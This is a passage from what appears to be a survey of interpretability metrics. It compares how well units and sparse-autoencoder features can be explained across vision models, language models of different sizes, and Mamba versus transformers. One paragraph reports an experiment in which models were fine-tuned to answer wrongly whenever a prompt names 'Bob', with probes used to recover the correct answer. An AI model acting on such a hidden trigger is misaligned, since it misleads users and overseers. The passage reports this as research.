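Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and scored it after each one. The score was above chance even before training. The reference images suggest that many units in the random network depend on colour, so some of the images that excite such a unit look alike. As with language models, a score above chance does not prove that a unit reflects something the network has learned.

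After one epoch, the average score had jumped to about 0.93. Most of the improvement came from later layers, while early layers did not improve. The average then declined slowly for the rest of training as accuracy went up.

To explain the fall in scores, Zimmermann and colleagues propose that the network first learns simple features that help a little with many categories. Blue, for instance, makes a fish more likely. Later the network replaces these with more complex features that improve accuracy but are harder to interpret. In the units they examined whose scores had fallen sharply, the images that excited the units did change from obvious visual patterns to less clear ones.

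Part of the decline could instead reflect features becoming more abstract without becoming harder to understand. The program scores a unit by how alike the images that excite it look, and pictures with large areas of blue look very alike. A unit that responds to things people can sit on might be just as easy to understand, but stools, sofas and park benches look less alike. People's answers match the program's scores well on fully trained networks, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not test people on the partly trained one.

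In either case, the peak is a reason not to choose a model by its score alone. After one pass through its training data, a network scores 0.93, higher than all 835 finished models, including GoogLeNet.

### SemanticLens and a partly opposite ranking

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) ranked some popular ImageNet models with a different program. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that excite it most and crops them to the part that excites it. A foundation model (DINOv2 by default for these measures) then turns each crop into a vector. A neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its vectors. The calculation leaves out images that don't excite the neuron, so elimination can't raise the score.

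A second measure, polysemanticity, indicates whether the images form separate groups. A clustering program divides the vectors into two groups and adds up the vectors in each. Polysemanticity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sums.

Suppose a neuron has two clear meanings, with ten of its images showing cats and ten showing cars. If similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them, the neuron's clarity is 0.43 and its polysemanticity is 0.88. Another neuron might have one vague meaning, with 20 images that all resemble one another at a similarity of 0.43. It has the same clarity, but its polysemanticity is only 0.12.

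Models can rank differently on clarity and polysemanticity. In one set of small networks that Dreyer and colleagues trained, ResNet34 had higher clarity than VGG-13 (45.0% against 41.8%) but also higher polysemanticity (91.9% against 83.3%).

Dreyer and colleagues compared popular models and found that vision transformers scored lower than ResNets, and that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks scored lower than larger ones. Neurons in the narrow ResNet18 were more polysemantic, which they attribute to a shortage of neurons. A more extensively trained and more accurate ResNet50 had clearer neurons than the ordinary version. The larger ResNet101 had more redundancy, meaning more of its neurons had a near-duplicate.

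Vision transformers also rank low on the Machine Interpretability Score, with ViT-B/32 and its CLIP version among the bottom three of the nine models from the human study. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the activation function is the cause. ResNets set negative activations to zero, which ties a high activation to one pattern, while vision transformers often use functions that make it easier to mix signals.

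The agreement is less reliable than it looks. Dreyer and colleagues found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and human judgments, but all the neurons in those studies came from ResNets. Their preferred cropping method also did not work on vision transformers, so they used a rougher substitute there. If its crops include more background, the images will look less alike and clarity will be lower for reasons unrelated to the neurons.

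For convolutional networks, better models have clearer neurons in SemanticLens, but higher accuracy is associated with lower scores in the large survey. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because SemanticLens covers only the penultimate layer, which feeds into the choice of a category, while the survey averages over nearly all layers. More training can make neurons in the penultimate layer specific to one category. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a mop-like feature that the ordinary ResNet50 uses for both actual mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. The better-trained version has a feature just for the dog. Pictures of a single breed look more alike than a mixture of dogs and mops, so the clarity score rises even if both neurons are easy to understand.

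The papers also test different models. SemanticLens compares a few ResNets with one another, while the survey pools hundreds of models of many designs. If the most accurate designs have less clear units for reasons unrelated to accuracy, accuracy could correlate with clearer units among ResNets but with less clear units across all models. Running both programs on the same layers of the same models would show whether the measures disagree, but neither paper does this.

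Dreyer and colleagues also found evidence that more training doesn't always make neurons clearer. They trained several networks on a small part of ImageNet and measured clarity during training. Between epochs 39 and 399, clarity fell from 45.7% to 43.3% in ResNet34 but rose slightly in VGG-13, from 42.2% to 42.7%. They acknowledge that the general decline contradicts their comparison of the two ResNet50 models, and suggest that networks trained on so little data may memorise it instead of learning features that generalise. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the decline in the Machine Interpretability Score, because that ResNet-50 was training on all of ImageNet and its accuracy was still improving.

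## Scoring language models of different sizes by program

The program used to survey 835 vision models compares pictures, but programs that score language models usually start from a written description of each unit, as in Heap and colleagues' test of random networks. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

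### Simulation and ablation scores

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and selected the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4, as the explainer, received these texts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 also served as the simulator, which used only the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token of some test texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description didn't help.

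Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. It identifies the most active token but misses the weaker one, and its score is 0.88. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant would not change the score, which makes it easier to compare models whose activations differ in size.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of test texts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost nothing to predict. In their class notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. This favors polysemantic neurons, because a neuron's top texts may all show the same one of its several features.

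A description can also predict when a neuron is active without capturing what the neuron does for the model. The ablation score is closer to that. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean).

D(simulated) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the neuron's activations are replaced with simulated ones. The divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. D(mean) is the same quantity when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.03 and the constant average changes them by 0.10, the score is 0.7. Bills and colleagues considered the ablation score the better measure, but it took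 a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which tracked it reasonably well.

### Low scores, and lower ones in larger models

Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI noted in its announcement that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

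Scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" with subject size, whereas making the explainer larger improved them only slowly. This was the first large result on scale for language models, and it seems to count against the hope that bigger networks have room for cleaner units.

The public data do not allow an easy check. OpenAI also released descriptions for GPT-2 small, but it warns in its release notes, copied by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, that the method differed slightly and the results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL. The notes also list a bug found in August 2023. The researchers had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function, so the recorded activations did not exactly match those of the original models.

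The decline has at least four possible explanations, and only some of them imply that larger models are fundamentally less interpretable.

One possible explanation is that single neurons are the wrong units. Bills and colleagues tested this in layer 10 by searching for directions that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to match the simulation better. After several rounds, the average top-and-random score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The subject, explainer and layer were the same, so the choice of units alone can account for a large difference in score. However, the search selected directions that score well, and GPT-2 XL may make no special use of them. The experiment also covers only one model, so it does not show that neurons become more polysemantic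 with size.

The decline could also come from averaging over layers. OpenAI suggested that the method works poorly for larger models "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Suppose neurons in the first 12 layers of any model score 0.30 on average and those in all later layers score 0.10. A 12-layer model then averages 0.30 and a 48-layer model with equally wide layers averages 0.15, although the first 12 layers of both are equally easy to explain. If scores depend instead on relative depth, so that the last quarter of any model is hard to explain, adding layers does not change the average. Comparing models therefore requires scores for each layer, plotted against both absolute and relative depth.

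Some neurons may also behave in ways too complex to summarise or represent concepts people have no word for, as OpenAI acknowledged. Its descriptions covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on what follows. A neuron that is active on full stops might be helping the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, but the description would be "full stops" in both cases. If larger models have more neurons that are hard to describe this way, the score reflects a real difficulty for human readers, but part of that difficulty comes from limiting each description to a sentence or two about the input.

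Finally, the explainer stayed the same while the subject grew, which could also lower the scores. We could separate this effect from the other causes by testing several explainers on several subjects. Suppose a weak explainer scores 0.20 on a small subject and 0.10 on a large one. If a stronger explainer scores 0.22 and 0.18, the weak explainer caused most of the gap. If it scores 0.25 and 0.15, the large subject's neurons are harder for both explainers.

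People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low, which suggests that a better explainer would raise neuron scores only modestly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe features and found that an explainer did better the more similar it was to the model it explained. Using the same explainer for every subject could therefore raise some subjects' scores for reasons unrelated to how clear their features are.

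Architecture also affects neuron scores. OpenAI raised scores by training models with different activation functions, and *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) found that the CRATE architecture scored higher than GPT-2-style models at every size tested.

### Detection scores for learned features

Most later work scores the features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Simulation is slow here because an autoencoder can have millions of features and the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers with answers to yes-or-no questions.

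They collected each feature's activations on 10 million tokens of web text. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, saw 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated the feature, and wrote a description. In the detection test, another language model, the scorer, reads the description and a set of passages and decides which of them activate the feature. One common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

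score = ½ · (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected).

Random guessing scores 0.5. Fuzzing, the variant Heap and colleagues used, tests whether marked tokens fit the description. A description that names the right words but not the right context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

The research group EleutherAI illustrates the possible errors with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Simulation scores favour the broad description because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

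Detection is not necessarily stricter. If the non-activating passages come from random text, few of them contain "stop". Suppose one in 100 does. The broad description then matches all the activating passages and wrongly matches 1% of the others, for a score of 0.995. If a larger model has more features that make such fine distinctions, descriptions that miss them will still score well, and the larger model will look easier to explain than it is. Using other sentences with "stop" as the non-activating passages would reveal the problem.

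In Llama 3.1 8B, learned features scored about 0.8 and neurons about 0.55. After the usual correction for guessing, these scores are 60% and 10% of the possible gain over chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) disputes the size of this advantage. It treats each neuron in a transformer's neuron layers as a stored memory, with its input weights as the key and its output weights as the value, and finds that these units come close to learned features in models as large as Gemma-2-9B. A study that scores neurons in a small model and learned features in a large one cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of unit type.

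Paulo and colleagues also give a reason why input-based descriptions may become harder to write as models improve. To predict from the text alone when a feature is active, the explainer has to approximate everything the subject model computes before that point. The explainer may be unable to do this if the subject model is solving a difficult problem, even though the feature's effect on the output could still be simple. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its input-based description has a detection score of only 0.6.

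For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They have the subject model write text with the feature artificially changed, then measure how much more probability the scorer assigns to the description after reading this text than after normal text. The interventions have to be equally strong, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat a few words, which are trivially easy to describe. If detection scores fell with model size while intervention scores did not, the likely cause would be more complex inputs rather than less clear features.

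### Giving a larger model the right dictionary

Several properties of a dictionary that affect detection scores tend to change with model size.

Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries score higher, as Heap and colleagues suspected, so letting the dictionary grow with the model can inflate the larger model's score. But a dictionary of fixed size leaves more of a larger model unexplained. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active entries stayed constant. Matching the reconstruction error would be fairer in this respect, but it would give the larger model a larger dictionary and probably a higher score.

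Larger dictionaries also have more features that are rarely active in the test. For a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 131,000 entries, 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. With about 16,000 entries, about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. A study that scores only features with many examples leaves out more of the larger dictionary, and the rare features it omits may be the hardest to describe. The share of rarely active features in the larger dictionary fell from 30% to 15% when the test used a collection of text closer to the dictionary's training data.

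Differences in sparsity can also affect scores. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compared autoencoders with 32 and 128 active entries per token. For two standard types, the less sparse version tended to get lower detection scores. If a larger model needs more active entries to represent the same text, its score may fall for this reason alone. A third type, trained to work at every sparsity up to 128, scored almost the same at both settings, so the decline is avoidable. Researchers who rely on published dictionaries can match sparsity only roughly. For the work on key-value memories, for example, the closest available dictionaries of one kind for Gemma-2-2B had 70 to 115 active entries, depending on the layer.

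Small samples of features can also produce false patterns. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), whose title refers to the length of activation vectors, not model size, compared three ways of training a dictionary on Qwen3-8B. In a pilot with 200 features, one method seemed better for rarely active features, but this advantage disappeared with 1,000 features. The overall shares of interpretable features were 19.2%, 20.1% and 21.3%, and the difference between the first two was no larger than chance would produce. Many comparisons of models use only 100 or 200 features per layer, which is too few to detect differences of this size.

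The same work shows that dictionaries with similar shares of interpretable features can have different numbers of them. The three dictionaries each had between 17,300 and 18,700 features that were ever active, so similar shares meant similar totals. Under another training procedure, one method kept more features active than the other, so it yielded more interpretable features in total, although its share was about the same. The same can happen when a larger model has a larger dictionary.

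### Gemma 3 at three sizes

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses dictionaries of the same size, 16,384 entries, for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In each dictionary, 10 to 20 entries are active at a time. The study's test is narrower than a detection test. It checks whether a feature with a label such as "diseases and conditions" is active when the same sentence appears in another language.

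Karne took 300 English sentences with translations into Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without changing any words. For each sentence, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, and kept those whose labels described content rather than, for example, a language or a type of punctuation. If a feature tracks its content, it should also be active on a reworded English sentence and on the Serbian translation. The miss rate is the share of these cases where the feature is not active.

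The table uses labels written by the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for all three sizes. The Serbian figures average the two alphabets.

| Relative depth | English reworded: 1B | 12B | 27B | Serbian: 1B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| About 50% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| About 65% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
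| About 85% | 5.9% | 10.0% | 7.9% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

In the late layers, labels carry over to Serbian much better in the larger models. At 85% depth, the miss rate is 54% for the 1B model, 33% for the 12B and 26% for the 27B. The difference between 1B and 12B is well outside the margins of error, but the difference between 12B and 27B is less certain. At 25% depth, the 1B model has the lowest miss rate. For reworded English, there is no consistent trend with size.

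This is one of the few results in which a larger language model does better with the dictionary size held constant. The difference probably reflects the models' knowledge of Serbian more than how easy their features are to understand. Karne finds that misses are most common for the forms of text that are probably rarest in the training data. A model with 27 billion parameters has more capacity to learn a rare language, so it could do better even if its labels are no better.

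A feature can also have a low miss rate because it is active on nearly everything. Karne checked this for the 27B model by pairing features with unrelated sentences. With the Gemini labels, the features were active in 13–19% of these cases, so some of the apparent successes are probably accidental. The tables for the two smaller models lack this control. The problem could be worse in larger models because the dictionary size is fixed. If 16,384 features must cover more concepts, each may be broader and therefore miss fewer translations.

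Karne also inspected 60 misses in the 27B model by hand, using labels written by Claude Sonnet. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences where the feature did not respond. In the remaining cases, the feature must have been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label does not cover. A label can therefore fit a feature's strongest examples well and still describe the feature poorly, as with the less extreme images in the tests on vision models.

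*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) covers an even wider range, from Gemma 3 270M to 27B, but it uses automated scores to compare groups of features within each model. Comparing detection scores directly across these models would require accounting for differences between their dictionaries.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

Two critiques from October 2026 concern the scores themselves. In the first, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules that give the right answers without using the description or even the words of the text.

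One data set consisted of fuzzing test results from Neuronpedia, a public directory of learned features. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, the activating passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed randomly, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their reconstructed positions, scored 0.969.

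OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL have a different flaw. Each file begins with the texts that activate the neuron most. Chen tested 400 neurons with a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts and none in the others. It reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen devised the rule after examining the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic, but a rule that contains no information about any neuron should not score close to GPT-4's simulations.

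This happens because a simulation score combines two achievements, predicting which texts excite a neuron and predicting which tokens do so within a text. Chen separates them as follows:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' average activations. η measures how much of the neuron's variation lies between texts. It is 0 if every text has the same average activation and 1 if activation never varies within a text. η̂ is the same measure for the simulation.

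Under this formula, one model can score higher than another even if the simulator is equally good on both. Suppose r_w = 0.2, r_b = 0.5 and η̂ = 0.5 for both models. If η is 0.3 for a typical neuron in the first model, the score is 0.24. If η is 0.6 in the second, perhaps because its neurons respond to the topic of a whole text, the score is 0.29. Differences in η could likewise have exaggerated or hidden part of the decline with subject size that Bills and colleagues found. Checking this would require the separate correlations for each size.

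Language models do not necessarily use this shortcut. In the few Neuronpedia passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also built a set of passages cut at random places in natural text, so that the position of the strongest activation is uninformative. On these passages, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, which shows that good descriptions contain real information.

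Jev's scores were higher on the Neuronpedia passages than on the natural ones for 44 of 49 features, although the passages also differed in length and content. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732, and Chen could not show that the shortcut had changed the order of the features. These results are therefore stronger evidence against comparing raw scores from differently built tests than against rankings within a single test.

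Chen recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description. For models of different sizes, this means measuring the baseline separately for each model, as the elimination baseline had to be for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Detection tests have the advantage that rules based on marks don't work on them, because their passages have no marked tokens.

### Features that dominate the activations

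The other critique is aimed at how researchers select test texts and average the results, not at the scores of individual features. Zhang and Wang give the example of a polysemantic feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. There is a 90% chance that it is never active in a random sample of 1,000 tokens. A scorer who answers "no" every time is then always right, whatever the description, and the feature is counted as well explained. Detection tests that deliberately include activating passages avoid this problem, but they can still miss the Los Angeles meaning if all the passages come from the feature's strongest activations and those happen to be about Socrates.

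Their objection to averaging concerns what they call dominance, the share of the total activation that a feature contributes on a given input:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|.

Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant features were harder to interpret than the rest and were more often near-duplicates of other features. They therefore propose replacing the plain average with DAME, an evaluation that takes dominance into account.

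The correction could easily change a ranking. For example, two models might each have a dictionary of 10,000 features, of which ten dominant ones score 0.60 and the rest score 0.85. Both models have a plain average of 0.85. Suppose the ten features carry 8% of the activation in the first model and 30% in the second, shares within the range Zhang and Wang observed. Weighting by activation then gives 0.83 for the first model and 0.78 for the second.

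Dominance also complicates the advice to compare dictionaries at the same sparsity. Zhang and Wang tested 18 combinations of dictionary type and size on GPT-2 small, and in 17 of them, sparser dictionaries concentrated more of the activation in a few features. Sparser dictionaries also tend to get higher detection scores. Making a large model's dictionary sparser may therefore raise its average score while moving more of the model's activity into features that are harder to interpret.

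## Comparing transformers with recurrent and state-space models

The language models compared so far were all transformers, so their parts corresponded. A Mamba layer has hundreds or thousands of channels, each of which stores only a few numbers, instead of a transformer layer's few attention heads. The layers don't correspond one to one either. A transformer layer moves information and then transforms it in a second step, while a Mamba block combines the two, so Mamba-130M has 24 layers and the similarly sized transformer Pythia-160M has 12.

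### Hidden attention in Mamba

There is nevertheless a way to write Mamba's computation as a kind of attention, which Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived. In the simplified channel from the beginning, the memory is h(t) = a(t) · h(t−1) + b(t) · x(t). Let the channel's output be y(t) = c(t) · h(t), and let the memory start out empty. After three tokens,

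y(3) = c(3) · [b(3) · x(3) + a(3) · b(2) · x(2) + a(3) · a(2) · b(1) · x(1)].

The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, just as in attention. In general, the weight that token j has in the output at token t is

w(t, j) = c(t) · a(t) · a(t−1) · … · a(j+1) · b(j).

If every b and c is 1, a(2) is 0.9 and a(3) is 0.5, the three tokens have weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 1. Unlike the weights of an attention head, these need not be positive or add up to 1. An earlier token's weight is also multiplied by every a(t) after it, up to the current position. Once one of these is zero, the token has no weight at any later position, whereas an attention head could still attend to it.

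These weights form a table with a row and a column for each token, like the table of an attention head, but Mamba has far too many tables to compare with a transformer's one by one. Each channel's memory holds N numbers, and each number has its own table. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision version of Mamba, which has 384 channels per layer, with a similar transformer, which has three heads per layer. If N is 16, a common choice, each Mamba layer has 6,144 tables, about 2,000 times as many as a transformer layer.

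Neither a count per head nor a percentage is therefore meaningful here. A head in that transformer applies one table to 64 numbers at once, while a Mamba channel applies its tables to a single number. Mamba's tables are also not independent, because the channels in a layer share much of the machinery for writing and reading. Ali and colleagues show that the channels differ only in how strongly they write and how quickly their stored information decays. Understanding 2,000 of them might therefore only require understanding one pattern that runs at different speeds.

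The tables are still useful for explaining single predictions. Ali and colleagues averaged them over channels and combined them across layers to get a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the answer. They tested such heatmaps for Mamba and a transformer in three ways. They masked the most relevant pixels first, which should make accuracy fall sharply, and the least relevant pixels first, which should leave it intact. They also checked how well each heatmap outlines the object. All figures are percentages, and those for the two masking tests are the model's accuracy averaged over the course of the masking.

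| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better): Mamba | Transformer | Least relevant masked first (higher is better): Mamba | Transformer | Outline (higher is better): Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 67.6 | 59.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

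Mamba does better than the transformer on the first test with two of the three methods and worse on the second with all three. Ali and colleagues suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy whichever pixels are removed first. The outline test favours Mamba with the first two methods and the transformer with the third. Ali and colleagues warn that these tests are for comparing explanation methods on one model and do not show that one model is more explainable than another. Their own results support the warning, because which model scores better depends on the test and the method.

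### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Researchers can also compare architectures by testing whether interpretability tools built for transformers work on other models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent models with fixed-size memory. One of their pairs is unusually well matched because Mamba 2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B are similar in size and were trained on the same text.

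The first tool, steering, computes the average difference between a model's activations when its answers show some behaviour and when they don't, then adds this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM. The gap is hard to interpret because activations differ in size between the models and the researchers did not rescale the steering vectors.

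The tuned lens, which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer, worked on both recurrent models and again outperformed the logit lens. Its predictions were less accurate for Mamba than for Pythia at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, which makes the early layers decode to the current token. Transformers can also share a table this way, so the lower accuracy isn't inherent to Mamba's architecture.

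For the third test, they fine-tuned the matched pair to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from the activations on easy questions without "Bob", and tested them on hard questions with it. Averaged over all the probing methods, Mamba scored 0.71 and the transformer, BTLM, scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The main table shows one large difference, 0.76 for Mamba against 0.52 for BTLM, but this looks like a copying error, since BTLM's results for that method in the appendix average 0.71. When the task was to detect that the model was in its "Bob" mode, BTLM scored slightly higher with all six methods.

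These tools carry over with small differences in both directions, but others need rebuilding first. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a prediction back to the input and assigns each input a share of the output, so the shares should add up to the output. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identified three components of Mamba where a basic version of the method breaks this rule. One is a gate that multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. In the simplest case, both numbers equal the input x, so the output is x². At x = 3 the output is 9, but the basic method multiplies the input by the slope and assigns it 3 · 6 = 18. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which halves the assigned share to 9. With this and similar repairs, the method explained Mamba much better than a direct transfer of LRP did. Someone who had tried only the direct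 transfer could have mistaken a flaw in the method for evidence that Mamba was hard to explain.

Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They studied how a Mamba model with 370 million parameters completes short stories in which three friends, say Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go somewhere and two of them then give a present to the third. The model has to supply the third friend's name, and it is right about 96% of the time. They replaced activations with ones from a prompt with different names and recorded where this changed the answer. Layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck. Both it and layer 15 appeared in every minimal set of layers that had to pass information between tokens.

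Each Mamba layer has a long-term memory and a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. In layer 39, this convolution moves each name one position forward before the memory stores it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same shift in a smaller Mamba when it continues a repeated sequence, as in the "Marie Curie" example. A transformer uses two heads to continue such a sequence. One marks each token with its predecessor, and the other uses that mark to find what came next. In the smaller Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines "Marie" and "Curie" at the token *after* "Curie", and the memory keeps the pair until "Marie" appears again. Neither team knows why the delay occurs.

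These circuits look about as simple as their transformer counterparts, but the comparison depends on the level of detail. "Layer 39" counts as one component yet contains roughly two thousand channels, while a component of a transformer circuit is usually a single head. Each model may also have several correct circuits for the same behavior, in which case comparing the sizes of two circuits means little. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines Mamba-2's tendency to write strongly to its memory at boundaries such as line breaks, and reports that this effect is easy to detect but has no unique location.

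### Matching the features of Pythia and Mamba

Sparse autoencoders avoid the mismatch between heads and channels because both kinds of model have a residual stream to train them on. Wang and colleagues used them to study how many of a transformer's learned features also occur in Mamba. They compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. They trained one autoencoder for every layer of both models, each with 24,576 dictionary entries.

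They then ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every Mamba feature and kept the highest value. A value of 1 means that some Mamba feature rises and falls with the Pythia feature on exactly the same tokens.

To interpret the average, they made two further comparisons within Pythia. The first replaced Mamba with a second Pythia model that started from different random weights. The second kept the same model and retrained only the autoencoders.

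| Pythia features matched with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia model | 0.76 |
| Features from retrained autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.74 between matched features in Pythia and Mamba. They also measured baselines, which is a much better design than reporting 0.74 alone. Retraining the autoencoders lowers the average to 0.81, and switching to a second Pythia model lowers it to 0.76, leaving only 0.02 to architecture. Over 60% of features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia. The same procedure found almost no similarity when applied to neurons instead of learned features. Repeating it with RWKV gave slightly lower correlations but a similar overall pattern.

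However, the 0.02 is probably too small. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidates to match in Mamba but only 294,912 in the second Pythia. The highest correlation tends to rise with the number of candidates. Drawing the same number of candidates from each model would correct for this.

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that these were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found similar single-token features in transformers with random weights. An untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba would probably share many of them too, because both receive the same tokens, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare such a pair. Their result is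 therefore strong evidence that changing the architecture affects the features little more than changing the random seed does, but weaker evidence that the two models have learned the same concepts.

### An overlap with no baseline

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, that 99.98% of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a feature in Pythia.

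They recorded only whether a feature was active on a token, counting any activation above zero. The overlap of two features is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. They used 10 million tokens of Wikipedia to find, for each of 12,288 Mamba features, the one with the greatest overlap among 32,768 Pythia features. They called a Mamba feature aligned if this overlap was above 0.35, and 12,285 features met this threshold.

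Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold by dividing the range of best overlaps they observed, 0.234 to 0.412, into categories. They acknowledge that these categories only describe the data and that they had no random baseline. Without one, we can't tell whether an overlap of 0.35 is high or is what unrelated features would produce.

The chance level is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose two features are independent, and each is active on a share p of the tokens. Both are active on p² of the tokens, and at least one is active on 2p − p². The expected overlap is

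p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens, their expected overlap is 0.005, so an overlap of 0.35 would be impressive. But the expected overlap rises to 0.35 when each feature is active on about 52% of tokens, and to 0.412, the highest value in the study, at about 58%. Features that are active on slightly more than half of all tokens would therefore count as strongly aligned even if they were unrelated.

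Only one of the two features has to be that active. If two unrelated features are active on shares p and q of tokens, their expected overlap is pq / (p + q − pq). A Mamba feature that is active on 36% of tokens therefore has an expected overlap of 0.36 with an unrelated Pythia feature that is active on 97%. Since the search keeps the best of 32,768 candidates, a single Pythia feature that is nearly always active could match thousands of Mamba features.

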